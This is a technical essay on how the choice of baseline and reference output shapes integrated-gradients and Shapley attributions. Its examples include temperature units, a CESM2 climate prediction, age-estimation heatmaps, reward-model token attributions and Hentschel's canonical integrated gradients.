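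| Scale | Forecast | Baseline with zero output | Attribution of a | Attribution of b | Share of b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celsius | 20 | (−5, 0) | 16 | 4 | 20% |
| Fahrenheit | 68 | (−13.9, 0) | 60.8 | 7.2 | 11% |
| Kelvin | 293.15 | (−141.6, 0) | 289.15 | 4 | 1.4% |

The weather, the instruments and the forecast are the same in all three rows, but b's share of the explanation falls from a fifth to almost nothing.

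With a fixed baseline, changing the output's units does not change how integrated gradients divide the attribution between features. Suppose we convert the output f to a new scale, h = c × f + d. To convert Celsius to Fahrenheit, c is 1.8 and d is 32. Adding d does not affect the slope, so the slope of h is c times the slope of f, and every attribution is multiplied by c. From the baseline (0, 0), a and b get 6 and 4 in both Celsius and kelvin, and 10.8 and 7.2 in Fahrenheit, which is a 60:40 split each time. The same holds for Shapley values, because they use only differences between outputs and d cancels in every difference. The constant d therefore affects the explanation only through the rule for choosing the baseline.

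Affine scale invariance doesn't help here because it concerns the scale of a feature, not the output. The proof in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (2011) that integrated gradients have this property also requires the baseline to stay the same point, expressed in the new units. Under the zero-output rule, however, changing the output scale changes the baseline to a different point.

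Changing the scale of the output changes what an output of zero means, though developers often don't think of it as a choice about explanations. Many standardise the outcome before training by subtracting its average and dividing by its spread. Zero then means the average outcome, which may be a sensible reference, but a user who converts the predictions back to dollars and again looks for a baseline with an output of zero will get a different one. Models of prices often predict the logarithm of the price, so zero means a price of one dollar, or one cent if the data are in cents.

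### When zero is a fair choice

Some quantities, such as rainfall and money, have a zero that doesn't depend on the unit. Changing the unit multiplies the output by a constant, so an output of zero stays zero. The zero-output rule therefore keeps the same baseline, and each feature keeps its share.

Someone must also want to compare the prediction with zero. "Why does the model predict 12 millimetres of rain rather than a dry day?" is a reasonable question, and there are plenty of dry days to use as baselines. Hardly anyone wants to know why a model predicts a house's price rather than a price of zero. Comparing tomorrow's temperature with absolute zero is useless too, even though absolute zero is a physical zero.

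Letzgus and colleagues explained the predictions of a neural network that estimates how much energy it takes to separate a molecule into its atoms. Zero has a clear meaning here, because it is the energy needed when the atoms are already separate. But with zero as the reference output, much of the energy was attributed to the atoms themselves, and a heatmap of paracetamol hardly distinguished strong bonds from weak ones. They then used the average energy per atom in molecules with only single bonds as the reference. The atoms' scores shrank, and paracetamol's double bond and its ring stood out. On 100 random molecules, stronger bonds got more energy with either reference, but with the second, the atoms' scores no longer obscured those of the bonds.

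The team retrained the network to change the reference in this comparison, so some of the difference between the heatmaps may come from the network rather than from the reference. The two networks were about equally accurate, but when the team stretched one bond in a molecule, one network predicted an energy change of 1.45 electronvolts and the other predicted 2.46.

### The reference output as part of the question

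Letzgus and colleagues argue that the user should specify the reference output as part of the question. For example, a user might ask why an item is worth 1,200 dollars rather than its usual 1,000, or why an auction brought in more than the seller's minimum price. A regression model has no decision threshold to serve as the reference, so they advise against applying methods built for classifiers to regression models without changes.

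If the reference output is ỹ, the attributions should add up to f(x) − ỹ, so the baseline has to be an input for which the model outputs ỹ. Usually many inputs give that output. Subtracting ỹ from the model's output isn't enough, because ỹ, like the constant d above, has no effect on slopes or differences.

Attributions have the same unit as the prediction, but they are differences from the reference. In the temperature example, an attribution of 4 degrees Celsius to b means that b accounts for a difference of 4 degrees between the forecast and the reference. In Fahrenheit this difference is 7.2 degrees, not 39.2, which would be the conversion of a thermometer reading. If a model predicts the logarithm of a price, an attribution corresponds to a factor that multiplies the price. With natural logarithms, an attribution of 0.1 means that the feature raised the price by about 10.5% relative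 to the reference.

To show how much the reference matters, Letzgus and colleagues trained a network to estimate people's ages from about 20,000 photographs of faces. They explained its estimates for people aged 1, 50 and 96, using 10, 40 and 80 years as references. For the 96-year-old, every facial feature counted towards old age with a reference of 10, but the explanation narrowed to the area around the eyes with a reference of 80. The 1-year-old's hat gained importance as the reference age rose, perhaps because the network treated it as white hair. The team picked these photographs as illustrations and read the heatmaps by eye, so the interpretations are guesses, but the heatmaps clearly change with the reference.

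They conclude that a nearby reference is often more interesting than a distant one, because a distant reference produces a large total in which the obvious differences between a child and an old person obscure the subtle ones. But a small total is more vulnerable to error. If a network's age estimates are typically off by five years, an explanation of why someone looks 83 rather than 80 may mostly explain the network's mistakes.

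### Which reference answers which question

| Reference output | Question it answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mean outcome | What sets this case apart from the average? | A house against the average sale price |
| Past value | What has changed? | A river's predicted flow against last week's |
| Target or limit | Why does this case miss or beat the target? | A building's energy use against the legal limit |
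| Subgroup mean | What is unusual within this group? | A girl's predicted adult height against the average for girls |

The mean outcome is the strongest candidate for a default. Hentschel calls it the neutral prediction for regression because a model would predict it with no information about the case, and argues that every other reference adds information. In *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution*, Hentschel (2026) applies the same reasoning to Shapley values, arguing that the question being asked should determine which cases to compare with. People commonly use the whole training set or a random part of it instead, for convenience.

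The mean outcome depends on the population, however, just as class frequencies do. It is also not always the neutral prediction, which Hentschel defines as the best constant prediction for the task. The best constant is the mean if the model minimises squared errors, but the median if it minimises absolute errors. Suppose houses in a city cost 400,000 dollars on average, with a median of 300,000 because a few are very expensive. The attributions for a house with a predicted price of 350,000 dollars then add up to −50,000 dollars if the reference is the mean and +50,000 if it is the median.

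The mean outcome also generally differs from the output for an average input. One of Hentschel's examples is the function (x₁ − 1)² + x₂, where both features have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The output averages 2, but the output for the average input is 1. The difference matters in practice because people tend to choose an input and accept whatever output it gives. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* lists a zero state, a mean state and a sample of the training data as possible baselines for SHAP, a popular family of methods for estimating Shapley values. For Hentschel's function, the zero state and the mean state both give a reference output of 1, and a large sample gives about 2.

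When the reference is a past prediction, both predictions have to come from the same model. If the developers retrained the model in between, part of the change in the prediction comes from the retraining and can't be attributed to any feature. The old input should go through the current model, even if the result differs from what the user saw at the time.

If the reference output is a target, the attributions explain how the prediction differs from it, not how to reach it. For example, if a building's predicted energy use is 180 kilowatt-hours per square metre and the limit is 120, the attributions divide the excess of 60. The owner might read them as a list of things to fix, but most of the 60 may go to the year of construction, which nobody can change.

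Using a subgroup's mean as the reference can hide the effect of the feature that defines the subgroup. Hentschel gives the example of comparing a newborn girl's predicted adult height with the benchmark for girls. All the baselines are then girls, so the feature "sex" is the same in the input and the baselines, and its attribution is zero. That makes sense for height. But if an auditor compares a woman's predicted salary with the average for women, sex will also get zero attribution, even if the model subtracts 5,000 dollars from every woman's salary. To detect that subtraction, the auditor needs a reference that includes men.

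### One climate prediction with four baselines

Mamalakis and colleagues tested how much the reference changes an explanation by explaining a single prediction four times. Their data came from 80 simulations of the years 1850 to 2100 with the climate model CESM2. From 2015 on, the simulations follow SSP3-7.0, a scenario in which the world continues to warm strongly. Each simulated year provides a map of average surface air temperatures with 10,512 grid cells.

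They trained a neural network to take one such map and predict that year's global mean temperature, averaged over all 80 simulations. Averaging removes most of the natural variation that differs between simulations, leaving mainly the temperature change due to outside influences such as greenhouse gases, volcanoes and the sun. The network therefore has to detect this signal in a map that also contains a lot of random variation. The network was small, with two hidden layers of eight and five neurons. They trained it on 70 simulations and tested it on the other ten, where its average error was 0.068 °C.

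The prediction they explained was for the year 2022 in the eightieth simulation. The network put the global mean at 15.4 °C, which was almost exactly right. They used integrated gradients and Deep SHAP, a fast approximation of Shapley values for neural networks, with four baselines:

| Baseline map | Output at baseline | Total to divide | Where the attributions were largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 °C everywhere | About 0 °C | 15.4 °C | Between 55°S and 55°N, and parts of Antarctica |
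| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1 °C | 1.3 °C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North and South America, Southern Ocean, North Pacific |
| The year 2025 | 15.7 °C | −0.3 °C | North Pacific, Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18 °C | −2.6 °C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, North Pacific |

The first explanation is about why the Earth isn't at freezing point, and the second is about global warming since the nineteenth century. The third and fourth are about why 2022 was cooler than a later period, so their attributions have to add up to a negative number. In the fourth, the attributions were negative over most of the globe.

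Completeness determines the totals and their signs, so they can be worked out without computing any attributions. The more informative result is that the important regions changed with the baseline. The Himalayas contributed strongly to the difference between 2022 and the nineteenth century but weren't prominent with the zero baseline. Many parts of the deep tropics were important only with the zero baseline. The two attribution methods gave nearly identical maps whenever they used the same baseline. Someone comparing integrated gradients from one baseline with Deep SHAP from another would have seen a large disagreement and might have thought the methods caused it.

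Mamalakis and colleagues interpret the first map as showing that the network has learned that the Earth stores its heat in the tropics and subtropics. The baseline of 0 °C is a simpler explanation for at least part of the pattern. They describe the task as nearly linear, and in a linear model an attribution is a coefficient times the input's distance from the baseline. A place with an annual average of 27 °C has a distance of 27, while a place near freezing has a distance close to zero, however much the network relies on it. Many places at higher latitudes are near freezing on average, so their attributions are small. With a baseline of zero kelvin, the distances would be about 300 and 273, and the contrast between these places would largely disappear.

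The Arctic and Antarctic warm a great deal in these simulations, but they contributed little to the explanations that used past or future averages. The team suspects that temperatures there fluctuate too much from year to year to be a reliable sign of global warming. The 2025 map also has a strong tropical Pacific pattern from ENSO, the natural oscillation that includes El Niño, but the attributions didn't highlight it. The team takes this to mean that the network has learned not to rely on ENSO.

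The comparison with 2025 is the least reliable of the four because its total is small. Between 2022 and the last three decades of the century, the predicted temperature rises by 2.6 °C in about 63 years. At that pace, three years would add roughly 0.12 °C, not the total of 0.3 °C. Some of the predicted warming may therefore come from natural variation in the 2025 map, in which case the attributions partly explain an error in the network's prediction.

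The experiment covers one prediction by one small network. That is enough to prove that the baseline can change which regions look important, but it is much weaker evidence about the climate, or even about which regions such networks use. Neighbouring grid cells have similar temperatures, so another network could rely on different cells and predict equally well. A larger and less linear network might also show bigger differences between the two attribution methods.

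### Reward models

Reward models also output a single number, but their zero is even more arbitrary than zero on the Celsius scale. A reward model scores a language model's answer to a prompt, and developers use these scores to train the language model to give better answers. They typically train the reward model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the better answer labeled. The standard approach, the Bradley–Terry model, treats the difference between the two scores as the logit of the probability that the first answer is better.

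Scores of 3 and 1 therefore give 88%, and so do scores of 103 and 101. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on this kind of training, notes that only differences matter, so adding a constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the constant can even differ between prompts, and warns against interpreting a raw score as an absolute measure of value. The logits of a classifier with several classes have the same problem, except that here the alternatives are answers instead of classes.

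The natural reference output is the score of another answer to the same prompt, because only the difference between the two scores has a fixed meaning. The attributions of that difference do too. For example, a feature with an attribution of 2 moves the model from being undecided between the two answers to an 88% probability of preferring the one being explained.

The prompt has to be the same in the input and the baseline because the model may add an arbitrary amount to all the scores for a given prompt. This amount cancels when we subtract the scores of two answers to the same prompt. If the baseline also replaces the prompt's words, the amounts for the two prompts don't cancel, and the attributions will spread the difference between them over those words.

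This argument applies only to models trained on comparisons. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) contrasts them with models that learn to predict people's ratings, for example on a scale from 0 to 4. These are ordinary regression models, and on that scale an output of zero means the worst rating. Their training error can be split into the error in the differences between answers to one prompt and the error in the average of those answers. The error in the average penalises adding an arbitrary constant to the model's outputs.

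Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also found that the scores of comparison-trained models are somewhat informative for comparing answers to different prompts. They took 378 prompts with four answers each and had six reward models, three of them trained on comparisons, pick the best 30% of all the answers. Random picks would have had an average helpfulness of 2.83 out of 4, and the models' picks averaged 3.20 to 3.33. The researchers then subtracted from each score the average score of twelve other answers to the same prompt. This removes any constant that a model adds to all its scores for a prompt. If such constants were pure noise, the picks should have improved, but they got worse for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. However, adding the same constant to every score for every prompt would not change the picks, so zero is still an arbitrary score.

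Most recent studies that attribute a reward model's score to individual words don't use another answer as the baseline. One obstacle is that the words in two answers rarely correspond one to one. If one answer has 80 words and the other has 200, it is unclear which word in the second should be the baseline for the fifth word in the first. Replacing each token (a word or piece of a word) with a filler avoids this problem.

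In *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization*, Koo, Yang and colleagues (2025) mask tokens and use SHAP and a related method, LIME, to estimate how much each token contributes to the score. The reference output is then the score of a fully masked text. To give the language model feedback on which tokens earned the reward, they convert the attributions into positive shares that add up to 1 and multiply the shares by the answer's score.

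The last step multiplies each token's share by the answer's score, so the rewards again depend on the score's arbitrary zero. Suppose two tokens have shares of 0.7 and 0.3. If the answer scores 1, they receive rewards of 0.7 and 0.3. Subtracting 2 from all the model's scores doesn't change its preferences, but this answer now scores −1 and the tokens receive −0.7 and −0.3. The token that contributed most to the score then gets the largest penalty. Multiplying the shares by the difference between this answer's score and another answer's score would prevent this.

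Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, use a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. They treat steps with positive scores as correct and steps with negative scores as mistakes, so zero is the boundary between the two, much as it is for a two-class classifier. To estimate the effect of replacing a token with a "null" token, they multiply the gradient at the actual token by the difference between the two tokens' embeddings. This is quick, but it has the weakness of any method that measures the gradient only at the input.

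They tried four null tokens and used the resulting rewards to train a language model. Its average accuracy on seven mathematics tests was:

| Null token | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Padding token, which fills up unused space | 53.8% |
| Average of all embeddings in the vocabulary | 52.5% |
| All-zero embedding | 51.4% |
| Token that marks the end of a turn | 50.3% |

When every token received the score of its step, with no token attributions, the accuracy was 50.6%, so using the end-of-turn token as the baseline was no better than not attributing at all. Wu and colleagues suspect that the end-of-turn token isn't neutral, because it signals a finished answer and the reward model scores answers partly on whether they are complete. The padding token almost never appears inside an answer. These accuracies are indirect evidence about which baseline gives the most accurate attributions, because they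 measure how useful the rewards were for training, and the team used only the size of each attribution, not its sign.

*Grad2Reward* (2026) multiplies the gradient by the embedding itself, which amounts to an all-zero baseline. It explains a judge, a language model that gives its verdict as a word, and the attributions divide up the logarithm of that word's probability. A logarithm of zero always means certainty, a probability of 100%.

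*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that padding tokens and zero embeddings are not neutral baselines for language models that generate one token at a time, because these models never learn to treat them as missing information. The paper's own model instead learns by filling in masked words, so its mask token stands for an unknown word and makes a natural baseline. Wu and colleagues can partly answer the objection because their padding token also marks the boundaries between documents in the training data, so the model has at least seen it, though a document boundary in the middle of a sentence is still a strange input.

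Two studies from 2026 do compare answers to the same prompt, and both avoid the problem of matching words. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, attributes the difference between the scores of a better and a worse answer to parts of the network instead of to words. Both answers pass through the same parts, so the parts always match, and taking the difference cancels any constant in the final score. But the attributions poorly predicted the effect of copying a part's activity from the worse answer into the better one. The rank correlation between the attributions and the measured effects averaged −0.26 for one reward model and −0.03 for another, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The test used only three pairs of answers per model, but it suggests that a sensible reference doesn't guarantee a faithful attribution.

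In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a language model to explain in words, rather than with numerical attributions, why one answer scored higher than another, for instance because it included a worked example. To check a description, they add the feature to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise its score, and remove it from the higher-scoring answer, which should lower its score, changing as little else as possible. Depending on the reward model and the explainer, 38% to 48% of the descriptions passed both tests, compared with 19% to 23% for an earlier method that uses a fixed list of features.

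## Finding inputs that give the chosen reference output

Choosing a reference output doesn't settle the baseline, because many inputs usually give the same output. Take Hentschel's function from the previous section, with its features renamed a and b:

f = (a − 1)² + b

The features are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If we take the average output, 2, as the reference output, every point on the curve b = 2 − (a − 1)² can serve as a baseline, including (1, 2), (2, 1) and even (10, −79).

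Suppose we want to explain the input (3, 1), whose output is 5. The two features don't interact, so integrated gradients and Shapley values give the same result: a gets the change in (a − 1)², and b gets its own change. The main ways of choosing a baseline lead to these attributions:

| Baseline | Reference output | Total to divide | Attribution of a | Attribution of b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked point, (1, 2) | 2 | 3 | 4 | −1 |
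| Mean input, (0, 0) | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Point nearest to the mean with an output of 2, (−0.37, 0.13) | 2 | 3 | 2.13 | 0.87 |
| Average over all data | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Average over data with outputs near 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.44 | 0.56 |

Four of the five rows divide the same total of 3, but b's attribution ranges from −1 to 1 among them.

### A hand-picked input

A single baseline is easy to show to a user, and the attribution method only has to run once. If the user asks for a comparison with a particular case, such as last year's scan, that case is the right baseline. Picking one input that stands for the absence of information is much harder.

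*OperatorSHAP* (2026), a method for estimating Shapley values in networks that work with physical fields, gives an example from fluid flow through porous material. Setting a cell's permeability to zero makes the cell watertight instead of removing the information about it. The paper advises using the field's average value instead, which also preserves the total mass. It warns that attribution maps from different baselines need not be correlated. However, its faithfulness scores hardly changed with the baseline, so they are little help in choosing between zero and the average.

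A hand-picked input also rarely gives exactly the desired output unless the developers train the model to produce it, as McCloskey and colleagues did with their empty molecule.

### The mean input

In a linear model, setting every feature to its average gives the mean prediction, so this input works if the mean prediction is the chosen reference output. In other models, the prediction for the average input usually differs from the mean prediction, even though that input seems an obvious way to represent a typical case.

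Hentschel's function shows why. Suppose a takes only the values −1 and 1, which average 0. Then (a − 1)² is either 4 or 0, which average 2, but at a = 0 it is 1. Because the curve bends upwards, spreading out the values of a raises the average output above the output at their average. A curve that bends downwards has the opposite effect. This is Jensen's inequality, and collecting more data doesn't remove the difference.

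Averaging only inputs that have the right output doesn't solve the problem either. The points (0, 1) and (2, 1) both have an output of 2, but the point halfway between them, (1, 1), has an output of 1.

The mean input may also be impossible. Housing data often records each neighbourhood as a separate yes-or-no feature, so the mean house lies partly in every neighbourhood.

### Searching for a single point

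One can change the mean input as little as possible to get the reference output. Hentschel suggests this for audits and similar situations that require a single baseline. In the example, the point nearest the mean input with an output of 2 is (−0.37, 0.13). Unlike the nearest boundary point of Morasso and colleagues, this baseline is the same for every prediction, but both depend on the units of the features in the same way.

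In *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (2020), Izzo, Lipani and colleagues use percentiles, which don't depend on units. They set the features that raise the output to one percentile of the training data and the features that lower it to the opposite percentile, such as the 90th and the 10th. They then increase the first percentile and decrease the second until the model gives the desired output. In a network with a single layer and continuous features, this search can reach any output that the network can produce. For deeper networks, they repeat the search backwards through the layers, which yields many baselines, and the computation required grows exponentially with the number of hidden layers.

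They tested the method on classifiers with a reference output of 50% and left regression to future work. To compare baselines, they replaced the features with the highest attributions by their averages, retrained the model and measured how much worse it became. Averaging over training examples did best on synthetic data, and their own baseline did best on credit card default data. They concluded that the two rank features about equally well.

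The percentile method relies on the output only rising or only falling as each feature increases. Hentschel's function falls as a increases to 1 and then rises, so two points on the percentile line have an output of 2. At (1.62, 1.62) both features are near their 95th percentile, and at (−0.62, −0.62) they are near their 27th. For the input (3, 1), the first point gives attributions of 3.62 for a and −0.62 for b, and the second gives 1.38 and 1.62, so the sign of b's attribution depends on which point the search finds.

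Hentschel's paper on Shapley values uses a point of this kind to argue that a single neutral point is unrepresentative and splits the total arbitrarily. The attributions it reports match those for the baseline (1.62, 1.62), which is far from most of the data. But (−0.37, 0.13) is also neutral and is an ordinary input, so the example doesn't show that all neutral points are unrealistic.

### Expected gradients

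Instead of looking for one suitable input, one can compute integrated gradients from many training examples and average the results. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, call this expected gradients:

EGᵢ = average over x′ and α of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′))

Each draw picks a random training example x′ and a random position α between 0 and 1 on the path between x′ and the input, then computes the gradient there. Averaging many draws averages over both the path and the baseline distribution. The attributions add up to the output for the input minus the average output over the baselines, so drawing baselines from all the training data makes the mean prediction the reference output. Lundstrom and colleagues show that this version of completeness holds for any baseline distribution, and that affine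 scale invariance also carries over. Sundararajan and Najmi describe the same averaging for Shapley values.

Erion and colleagues wanted to penalise a network during training for undesirable attributions, such as very different scores for neighbouring pixels. Integrated gradients would have needed dozens or hundreds of gradients per example at every training step. With random draws, one extra gradient was enough, because the errors average out over training.

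They also compared expected gradients with ordinary integrated gradients on synthetic data, using 18 scores that measure how keeping or removing the highest-ranked features changes the output. Expected gradients did better on 17 of them, with a reported p-value of 0.00007. That calculation treats the scores as independent tests, although they all come from the same data and many are variations on one another. The margins were also small, for example 3.73 against 3.67.

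Averaging over baselines makes it less likely that a feature gets no credit because it matches the baseline. A black pixel, for example, differs from the same pixel in some training images, so it can still get credit. Averaging also takes more computation. Sturmfels and colleagues found that with the same number of samples, expected gradients came less close to satisfying completeness than integrated gradients did. They also ask whether the method has "simply postponed the problem", since the user now has to choose a distribution instead of an input.

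An average can also hide large attributions that cancel. In the delivery example, the 3-kilogram parcel's weight gets an attribution of 4 dollars relative to a 1-kilogram parcel and −4 dollars relative to a 5-kilogram one. If these are the only baselines, the average is zero, although weight matters in both comparisons.

The baselines don't need equal weights. *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients* (2025) scores each baseline for the image being explained and gives better-scoring baselines more weight. Its theoretical argument assumes that better-scoring baselines tend to put more of their positive attribution on the relevant features, which is hard to check when nobody knows which features are relevant. Because the weights differ from image to image, so does the reference output, and two images with the same prediction can have different attribution totals.

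### Averaging over inputs with the right output

Expected gradients can give the right reference output on average even if hardly any single baseline has that output. Some baselines may have outputs far above the mean and others far below it. Hentschel's canonical integrated gradients average over training examples whose individual predictions are close to the reference output. The procedure for a regression model is:

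1. Take the mean outcome in the training data as the reference output f₀.
2. Compute the gap rᵢ = f(xᵢ) − f₀ for every training example xᵢ.
3. Give each example a preliminary weight proportional to exp(−½(rᵢ/τ)²). The bandwidth τ controls how quickly the weight falls as the gap grows.
4. Adjust the weights as little as possible so that the weighted average prediction is exactly f₀.
5. Compute integrated gradients from each example and take the weighted average.

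Step 4 is necessary because there may be more examples just above f₀ than just below it. If qᵢ are the preliminary weights, scaled to add up to 1, the adjusted weights wᵢ are those that minimise

Σᵢ (wᵢ − qᵢ)² / qᵢ

subject to three conditions: the weights add up to 1, the weighted gaps add up to 0, and no weight is negative. Without the last condition, the solution is

wᵢ = qᵢ × (1 − μ(rᵢ − μ)/σ²)

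where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the gaps under the preliminary weights. If this formula makes a weight negative, setting that weight to zero and rescaling the others would generally spoil the average again, so one has to solve the full problem with a standard optimisation routine.

Suppose f₀ is 2, τ is 0.2, and three training examples have predictions of 1.9, 2.2 and 3. Their preliminary weights are 59%, 41% and almost zero, which give a weighted average prediction of 2.02. The correction changes the first two weights to 67% and 33%, which brings the average to exactly 2.

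The procedure works only if f₀ lies between the lowest and highest predictions for the training data. If the model never predicts anything as low as the mean outcome, no set of positive weights can produce that mean. Hentschel advises treating this as a sign that the model is badly calibrated or that the data have changed, rather than forcing a baseline.

A small bandwidth τ keeps only examples whose predictions are very close to f₀, which may leave too few for a stable average. A large τ includes examples with predictions further from f₀, and the result approaches expected gradients. Hentschel sets τ to the 5th percentile of the training examples' absolute gaps. The paper also recommends reporting the effective number of baselines, 1/Σwᵢ², which equals the number of examples if all weights are equal and is lower if a few dominate.

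The percentile rule doesn't quite fit the paper's theory. The estimate converges to an average over exactly neutral inputs only if τ shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows, but the 5th percentile settles at a fixed value. Hentschel's paper on Shapley values acknowledges that a fixed percentile is not exact even with unlimited data, and gives a formula for a bandwidth that shrinks at a suitable rate.

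For a classifier, the reference output is the average of the model's class probabilities, converted to centred logits. The gap then has one number per class, and an example is close to neutral only if all of these numbers are small.

### A wrong total and a different division

Hentschel applied three of these methods to a million random inputs of the two-feature function and averaged the attributions:

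| Method | Average attribution of a | Average attribution of b | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean input | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1 |
| Expected gradients | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0 |
| Canonical integrated gradients | 0.44 | −0.44 | 0 |

The average output is 2, so the differences from a reference output of 2 should average zero. The mean input has an output of 1, so using it as the baseline makes the differences average 1. The attributions then add up to the difference from 1, not the difference from 2 that the user asked about. Adding 1 to the reference output afterwards wouldn't fix this, because there is no rule for choosing which feature's attribution to reduce.

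Expected gradients and canonical integrated gradients give the right total but divide it differently because (a − 1)² has a skewed distribution. It averages 2 because of a few very large values, but it is below 1.1 for about half of all inputs. With a typical a, the output therefore reaches 2 only if b is above average. Among inputs with that output, b averages about 0.44 instead of 0, so canonical integrated gradients compare b with 0.44.

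For this function, the methods differ by the same amounts for every input. Compared with canonical integrated gradients, expected gradients attribute 0.44 less to a and 0.44 more to b. Using the mean input as the baseline attributes 0.56 more to a and 0.44 more to b, which adds up to the extra 1.

Inputs with an output near 2 also resemble one another more than randomly chosen inputs do, so the attributions vary less between baselines. Expected gradients would need 3.83 times as many random baselines to reach the same precision here.

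### Handwritten digits and house prices

Hentschel also tested the methods on two real datasets. The first contains 1,797 images of handwritten digits, each 8 × 8 pixels. A small neural network trained on 1,257 of them classified 98.1% of the other 540 correctly. The second contains 2,930 house sales in Ames, Iowa, with 80 features per house. A network trained on half of the sales predicted the logarithm of the price and explained 78.5% of its variation in the other half.

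To measure overall importance, Hentschel averaged the absolute attributions of each feature over all test cases. By this measure, the realistic baselines agreed almost perfectly. They agreed much less about which feature mattered most in a single case:

| Comparison with canonical integrated gradients | Digits | House prices |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of overall importance, expected gradients | 0.989 | 0.996 |
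| Correlation of overall importance, mean input | 0.990 | 0.995 |
| Same top feature, expected gradients or mean input | 55–59% of images | 80–83% of houses |

For digits, the black image agreed least with canonical integrated gradients, with a correlation of 0.754. It typically shared two or three of the five most important pixels with the canonical method, while the other two methods shared about four.

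A developer could use any of the realistic baselines to learn which features a house-price model uses in general, but changing the baseline would change the main reason given for a single house's valuation about one time in five. Some of these disagreements are probably near-ties, where a small change in the scores swaps the top two features. In the housing data, different baselines typically gave a single house attributions in almost the same proportions, with a median cosine similarity of 0.99, where 1 means identical proportions.

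The differences in the reference output were small but not negligible. The average log price was 12.014. The model predicted 11.948 for the mean input, which corresponds to a price about 6% lower. The 1,000 random baselines used for expected gradients had an average prediction of 12.002, about 1% lower.

Much of the speedup Hentschel reports for canonical integrated gradients comes from using fewer baselines. Explaining 1,000 houses took 1.5 seconds with canonical integrated gradients, using 123 baselines, and 18.7 seconds with expected gradients, using 1,000. With all 1,465 training houses as baselines, canonical integrated gradients took 17.6 seconds. Expected gradients would also be faster with fewer baselines, but would have more random error, so the fair comparison is how many baselines each method needs for the same precision. For digits, expected gradients needed only about 8% more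 baselines.

The digit experiment may also be a weak test of neutral baselines. The network's log loss on the test images was 0.062, which corresponds to a typical probability of 94% for the correct digit. The neutral output is about 10% for each digit, and a network this confident can't give many images outputs close to that. The weighted images are therefore probably a mixture of confidently classified digits whose logits average out. The effective number of baselines is consistent with this, at about 341 of 1,257 images, or 27%, compared with 8% of the training houses. Spreading the weight this evenly makes the method more like expected gradients, which would help explain why the two agree.

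### Is the canonical baseline canonical?

Hentschel calls the method canonical because it compares each case with the neutral prediction. Other questions need different baseline distributions. For example, to explain why a bank rejected a loan application rather than accepting it, Hentschel would compare the application with accepted ones.

The supposedly canonical comparison with the neutral output depends on the scale the developer chose for the model's predictions. The housing model predicts the logarithm of the price, and the average of the logarithms corresponds to about 165,000 dollars, the geometric mean of the prices. The geometric mean is always below the ordinary mean when prices differ. A model trained to predict dollars would have the ordinary mean as its neutral output.

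Hentschel's two papers also define the neutral output differently. For regression, the integrated gradients paper uses the mean outcome, while the Shapley values paper uses the mean prediction. In the housing data, these means differ by 0.025 on the log scale, or about 2.5% of the price. For classifiers, the integrated gradients paper averages the probabilities and then converts them to logits, while the Shapley values paper averages the logits. Suppose a two-class model gives one case a probability of 50% and another 99%. Averaging the probabilities gives 74.5%, but averaging the logits and converting back to a probability gives about 91%.

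Any baseline distribution with an average output of 2 gives the same total, but Hentschel also requires each baseline to have that output. Hentschel argues that an input with an output of 10 isn't neutral, even if another input with an output of −6 brings the average to 2.

The case against this requirement is clearest for the input (0, 0). Here b has its average value, has no connection with a, and affects the output linearly. Expected gradients attribute 0 to b, which seems natural because nothing about b is unusual. Canonical integrated gradients attribute −0.44, because inputs with an output of 2 tend to have a higher b. This is true of neutral inputs, but a user could easily misread the attribution as meaning that this input's b is low. Expected gradients are better for explaining how a case differs from a randomly chosen one.

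Hentschel acknowledges that the methods answer different questions, but then treats canonical integrated gradients as the quantity to estimate and calls the others biased and inconsistent estimators of it. By this standard, any method that answers another question is biased. One could equally take expected gradients as the target, which would give canonical integrated gradients a permanent bias of 0.44 for a and −0.44 for b. A stronger criticism of the mean input is that its attributions have the wrong total. This holds for anyone who wants to compare with the mean prediction, however they prefer to divide the total among the features.

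The claim that the canonical baselines remove random variation holds only for repeated runs on the same data. A new training sample would give different attributions, a limitation discussed in Hentschel's second paper. Software for Shapley values usually accepts only equally weighted baselines, so the paper's method selects a fixed number of training examples with neighbouring predictions and shifts this selection until its average is as close to neutral as possible. With 101 baselines, the average attributions for the two-feature function were 0.62 and −0.56, instead of 0.44 and −0.44. The two attribution methods agree exactly on this function, so the difference comes from the particular inputs used. An average over 101 neutral inputs has a chance error of about 0.1 here.

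### Unrealistic inputs on the path

Even when the baseline is a real input, the inputs along the path can be unrealistic. On the straight line from a newborn (0 years, 50 centimetres) to an adult (40 years, 180 centimetres), the halfway point is a 20-year-old who is 115 centimetres tall. A model trained on hardly anyone like this may predict almost anything, and integrated gradients include its slope at that point. Shapley values use even stranger combinations, such as a 40-year-old who is 50 centimetres tall.

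Hentschel objects to single neutral points partly because the line from such a point may cross regions not covered by the training data. A line that starts at a real input can also cross such regions. Sturmfels and colleagues note, for both integrated gradients and expected gradients, that a blend of two photographs is generally not an image from the training distribution.

How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. In the debate over Shapley values that Hentschel summarises, one side wants attributions to describe the model as it is, even on unrealistic inputs. The model's behaviour on people who could not exist can then affect the explanation for a real person. The other side wants to use only realistic combinations of features, which requires estimating how the features depend on one another. The resulting attributions can give credit to a feature that the model ignores,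 as in the diabetes example of Sundararajan and Najmi.

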